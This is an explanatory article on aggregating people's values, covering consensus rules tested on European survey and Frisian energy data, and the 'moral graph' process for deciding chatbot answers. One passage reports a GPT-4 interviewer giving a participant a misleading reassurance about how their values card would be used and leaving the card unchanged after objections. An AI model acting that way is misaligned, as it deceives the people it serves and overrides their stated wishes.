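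Lera-Leri and colleagues connect the last rule with Rawls's concern for the worst-off members of society. The connection is loose, because Rawls meant people with the fewest resources and opportunities, while the worst-off person here is the one who disagrees most, who could be a wealthy landowner.

### What a false answer can achieve

If the first person falsely reports 0 instead of 0.1, the worst-off rule's result moves from 0.5 to 0.45, closer to what that person wants. The average also falls, from 0.4 to about 0.37. The majority-leaning rule's result stays at 0.2, and no false report would bring it closer to 0.1, because reports below 0.2 leave it unchanged and reports above 0.2 raise it.

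The third person can retaliate by reporting 1, which brings the result under the worst-off rule back to 0.5. Once one person has reported 0 and another has reported 1, the result is 0.5 whatever everyone else reports. Liscio and colleagues warn that even one false report can significantly change the result under this rule. An honest mistake can have the same effect, for instance if software attaches the wrong value to one person's comment.

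### Thirty-four countries and 795 residents

Lera-Leri and colleagues tried their method on the European Values Study, a large opinion survey. They treated each of 34 countries as one individual choosing between religiosity and permissiveness. A country's preference for religiosity was the share of its people who called religion important in their lives, and everyone else counted toward permissiveness. This is a crude measure, and they present the test only as an illustration.

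In *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (2024), Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues repeated the test with more settings. Religiosity ranks first when the consensus is above 0.5.

| Rule | Every country counts equally | Countries count by population |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| p = 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| p = ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

Counting by population favors permissiveness under the first two rules because Germany, France and Great Britain are large and fairly secular. It makes no difference under the last rule, which depends only on the two extremes, Georgia at 0.94 and Czechia at 0.22. The point halfway between them is 0.58.

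When countries count equally and p is 1, religiosity and permissiveness tie in the researchers' figures, with 17 countries on each side of 0.5, although the researchers report a narrow win for religiosity. The two middle countries are Lithuania (0.48) and Russia (0.51), and every number between them gives the same total distance from the countries' values. The reported result of 0.504 is therefore one of many equally good answers, some of which put permissiveness first.

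The 2024 paper also combined the estimated value rankings of 795 people from the energy consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân. When the rankings were averaged, cost-effectiveness came first (position 2.14 out of 5) and nature second (2.53), while leadership, cooperation and self-determination tied at about 2.9. Under the worst-off rule, all five values tied at exactly 3. In a group this large, at least one person ranks each value first and another ranks it last, and the halfway point between those positions is 3.

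The worst-off rule cuts the largest gap between a resident's ranking and the consensus from three places to two, and raises the average gap by only 8%. But it produces a five-way tie, from which a municipality learns nothing.

The majority-leaning rule had a similar problem with the table that records which values each option serves. The most common link, between leadership and having the municipality take the lead, appeared in only 45.2% of residents' tables. Since no link reached a majority, the consensus table linked no option to any value. Averaging the tables at least preserved the percentage for each link.

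### Several compromises instead of one

An average can also describe a view that nobody holds. *Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) gives the example of security, which some Americans associate with gun control and others with owning a gun. Averaging their judgments of a gun law would suggest that security is barely relevant to it. The researchers recommend splitting the value into "public security" and "personal security" or finding a separate consensus for each group.

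Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues designed a method for finding several consensuses. Each person has a value system, expressed as numbers, and a limit on how far they will concede. A computer links people whose values are within each other's limits. In each round, it moves everyone's numbers a little toward those of the people they are linked to, while pulling them back toward their starting points. The pull back is stronger for the values a person cares about most. Links break when two people's numbers are too far apart, and new links can form when numbers come close enough. Each connected group ends up with one agreement.

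With a limit of 0.3, the people who gave safety 0.1 and 0.2 would settle between those two numbers, and the person who gave it 0.9 would remain apart.

The number of groups depends heavily on the limits. The 876 participants in the Frisian consultation formed 45 groups under the strictest limits, many with a single member, then 8, 3 and 1 as the limits loosened. With 8 groups, becoming a major energy supplier to the rest of the Netherlands was the best option for one group and the worst for another. Under the limits that produced those 8 groups, European countries formed two groups, one mostly Western and the other mostly Eastern but including Italy and Portugal.

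The researchers describe the limits as what people are willing to concede, but they didn't ask anyone. They calculated the limits from the distances between participants and gave everyone the same ones. Several agreements represent a divided population more accurately than one, but they don't settle what officials should do when only one policy is possible, as when deciding whether to build a wind farm on a hill.

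### Who chooses the principle

Whoever chooses p has considerable power, because the choice can change which value comes first. Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest matching the principle to the decision. They recommend the majority-leaning rule when turnout is high and representative, the worst-off rule for decisions such as replacing stairs with ramps, and a rule between the two when poorer residents are underrepresented. The last suggestion works only if the missing residents have unusual values, because a higher p gives more weight to outliers of every kind.

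It is also hard to know how strong an intermediate setting is. In the Frisian data, the consensus is equally far from both extremes when p is about 3. In the European data, that point lies between 2 and 3, so the same value of p can favor the majority in one consultation and the outliers in another.

Trevorrow and Ajmeri, in *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*, want the people affected to choose the principle. Each person states how strongly they prefer the utilitarian or the egalitarian principle, and the method combines the answers into one value of p, which it uses to combine everyone's values. They tested it with real survey data on values but invented the preferences about principles, so we don't know how people would answer. The method also needs a rule for combining those preferences. They run the calculation under a range of principles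 and average the results, but people might dispute that choice too.

People may not choose a principle impartially either. Someone who knows they are in the majority has a reason to favor utilitarianism. A city could reduce this problem by choosing the principle before anyone sees the rankings.

### The moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, reject averaging altogether. They argue that people's values improve as they meet new situations and notice what they had overlooked, and that an average throws this learning away. They designed a process for deciding how a chatbot should answer difficult questions:

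1. A participant picks a question that a user might ask, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about whether to have an abortion, and says what the answer should take into account.
2. A chatbot based on GPT-4 interviews the participant about what they pay attention to in such choices. If they reply with a slogan or a rule, it asks what good the rule protects, when they have lived by it, or whom they admire for doing so.
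3. The chatbot writes a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. The participant can ask for changes. Software merges cards that seem to express the same value.
4. GPT-4 writes stories about people who move from one value to another. Each participant reads three and says whether the person in the story became wiser.
5. If most participants agree that the person did, the software draws an arrow from the first value to the second for that kind of situation. The resulting network is the moral graph.

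The cards list only things people care about for their own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend might check whether it is open and whether it is quiet enough for an intimate talk, but only the second check would go on a card.

One value is "wiser" than another in a given situation if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other, because the wiser value clarifies what mattered about the other or balances it with further concerns. When asked about a boy who refuses to do his homework, participants judged that moving from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity was a gain in wisdom. Both values aim at a sense of achievement, and participants thought curiosity was the better way to reach it. They saw no such relation between curiosity and a healthy family environment, which are different goods.

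The researchers find the winning values using PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages. A value gains more from an arrow that comes from a value that has attracted support. If some participants prefer curiosity to discipline, and others prefer a third value to curiosity, the third value benefits from both judgments. This assumes that the judgments form a chain, and Klingefjord and colleagues say that assumption needs more research.

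### Five hundred Americans

The trial's 500 participants matched the American population overall by age, sex and political affiliation. Half of them finished within 15 minutes, and 97% arrived at a values card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. It contained one small loop, comparable to a voting cycle, and the researchers ignored this loop when ranking the values.

Afterward, 89.1% of participants felt that the process had represented them well, 75.2% had gained respect for the other participants, and 70.3% had learned something about others' values. On these and similar questions, the process scored higher than one in which two comparison groups of 300 people submitted short statements and voted on each other's. An interview about one's own life is likely to feel more personal than voting on statements, regardless of how the results are used.

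The paper also reports that 89% found the outcome fair, but it describes this figure in two ways. In the main text, participants saw their own value beside one that others had voted wiser and one voted less wise, and 89% agreed that theirs was placed fairly. In an appendix, 89% of those whose value had lost endorsed the winning value over their own. The second claim is much stronger, because a person can accept that the votes were counted properly and still think the other participants were wrong.

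One finding suggests that the graph can pick out good ideas that are not especially popular. In the 60 conversations where someone said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "informed autonomy", which appeared in 22%. As more participants' judgments came in, this value rose to the top of the PageRank results but fell slightly in a simple vote count. The finding covers only one value on one question, so it is more an encouraging example than a test.

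Participants were also about as likely to choose cards written for a different question (38.3%) as those written for their own (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the values carry over to new situations. It could equally mean that the cards are so general that the same one could fit a question about abortion or a question about homework.

### Whether the interviewer steers the result

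A published transcript gives reason to worry about the chatbot's influence. One participant first said that abortion was murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. After several questions, the chatbot produced a card called "Religious Adherence", an instruction for ChatGPT to help users follow their religious beliefs. The participant objected that this should apply only to Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their beliefs would violate the participant's own faith.

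The chatbot answered that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users". This was misleading, since the exercise was meant to build a shared guide for a chatbot. The participant refused again, the chatbot reassured them again, and they finally agreed, "but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked them for submitting their value, and the transcript shows no change to the card. Other participants later voted that a value called "faith-anchored personal growth" was wiser.

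By then, the participant's original claim had disappeared. Klingefjord and colleagues consider this a strength because they want to find the personal values behind slogans, and they say that many conflicts disappear when they do. But the belief that a fetus has a soul is a serious reason, and it is close to the center of the disagreement over abortion. Some of the agreement in the graph may exist because the format leaves out such beliefs.

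The stories are a second possible source of influence, because the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people and that they don't know how much, and they suggest using participants' real stories instead. Showing half the participants the reverse story, in which a parent moves from curiosity to discipline, would be a simple check. If most of them also called that parent wiser, the way the stories were written would be determining their answers.

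The researchers defend the interviews by pointing out that people who began with ideological answers felt as well represented by their values as everyone else did. If the chatbot had been trying to convert them, they might have complained. But the choice blindness experiments found that people often accept and defend answers they never gave, so the absence of complaints is weak evidence that the chatbot wasn't trying to convert them.

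### Mistakes, minorities and objections

A calculation takes each ranking as final, even if the resident would have answered differently a week later. The moral graph instead treats some changes of mind as learning and is meant to record their direction. When two values conflict, participants can assign them to different situations or find a third value that balances them. The graph leaves out the roughly 4% of conflicts that nobody could settle this way. However, the researchers do not report asking anyone to judge the same story twice, so some of the graph's arrows could reflect ordinary wavering.

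A minority's influence depends more on the rule for combining values than on the approach. The majority-leaning calculation gives the same answer however strongly a minority disagrees, while the worst-off rule gives great influence to whoever is most extreme. In the moral graph, a value that few people hold can win if others recognize it as wise, as informed autonomy did, but a value that most people find unwise will lose even if its supporters care about it deeply. Those supporters also have no separate consensus of their own.

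Participants have a better chance of correcting how their values are recorded in the moral graph than in a calculation, because they see their own card and can dispute its wording. However, the transcript shows that the chatbot may not act on what they say. Participants can also trace each arrow in the graph to the votes behind it. Anyone with the data can check a calculation's arithmetic, but residents can't object to their estimated ranking if they never see it. Liscio and colleagues argue that any such system needs explicit channels for dissent. Neither approach has a real appeal procedure yet. Participants who thought their value's position in the graph was unfair could say so in a survey, but the graph did not change.

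### From values to rules and budgets

In a 2023 project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic asked Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on those with broad support. Klingefjord and colleagues object that many of the popular statements, such as "The AI should be fun," were too vague to guide behavior.

To show how values cards could do better, one of the researchers held a single conversation with GPT-4, playing a parent whose child refuses to take Ritalin, and GPT-4 looked up the winning value for each turn. When they published the paper, the researchers were training a model on a larger moral graph and did not yet know whether people would prefer it.

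Abia Alonso and colleagues propose using values in participatory budgeting, in which residents suggest and vote on projects for their city to fund. There were more than 10,000 such programs worldwide in 2021, but turnout is usually low. Paris has one of the most successful programs, and 137,622 people, about 6.5% of residents, voted there in 2023. Low turnout tends to favor projects that benefit wealthier people.

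A city could survey the values of the whole population and choose projects that fit both the votes and those values. Abia Alonso and colleagues report that Serramia and coauthors tried this on real data and found a compromise that satisfied both voters and nonvoters. They also suggest choosing the consensus ranking that leads to a budget as close as possible to the budgets that individual residents' values would produce.

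The test used existing data, so it can't show how residents would react if a calculation about what everyone else values led their city to turn down a project they had voted for. A city that tried this would at least have to publish the survey, the rule and the projects that would have won on votes alone.
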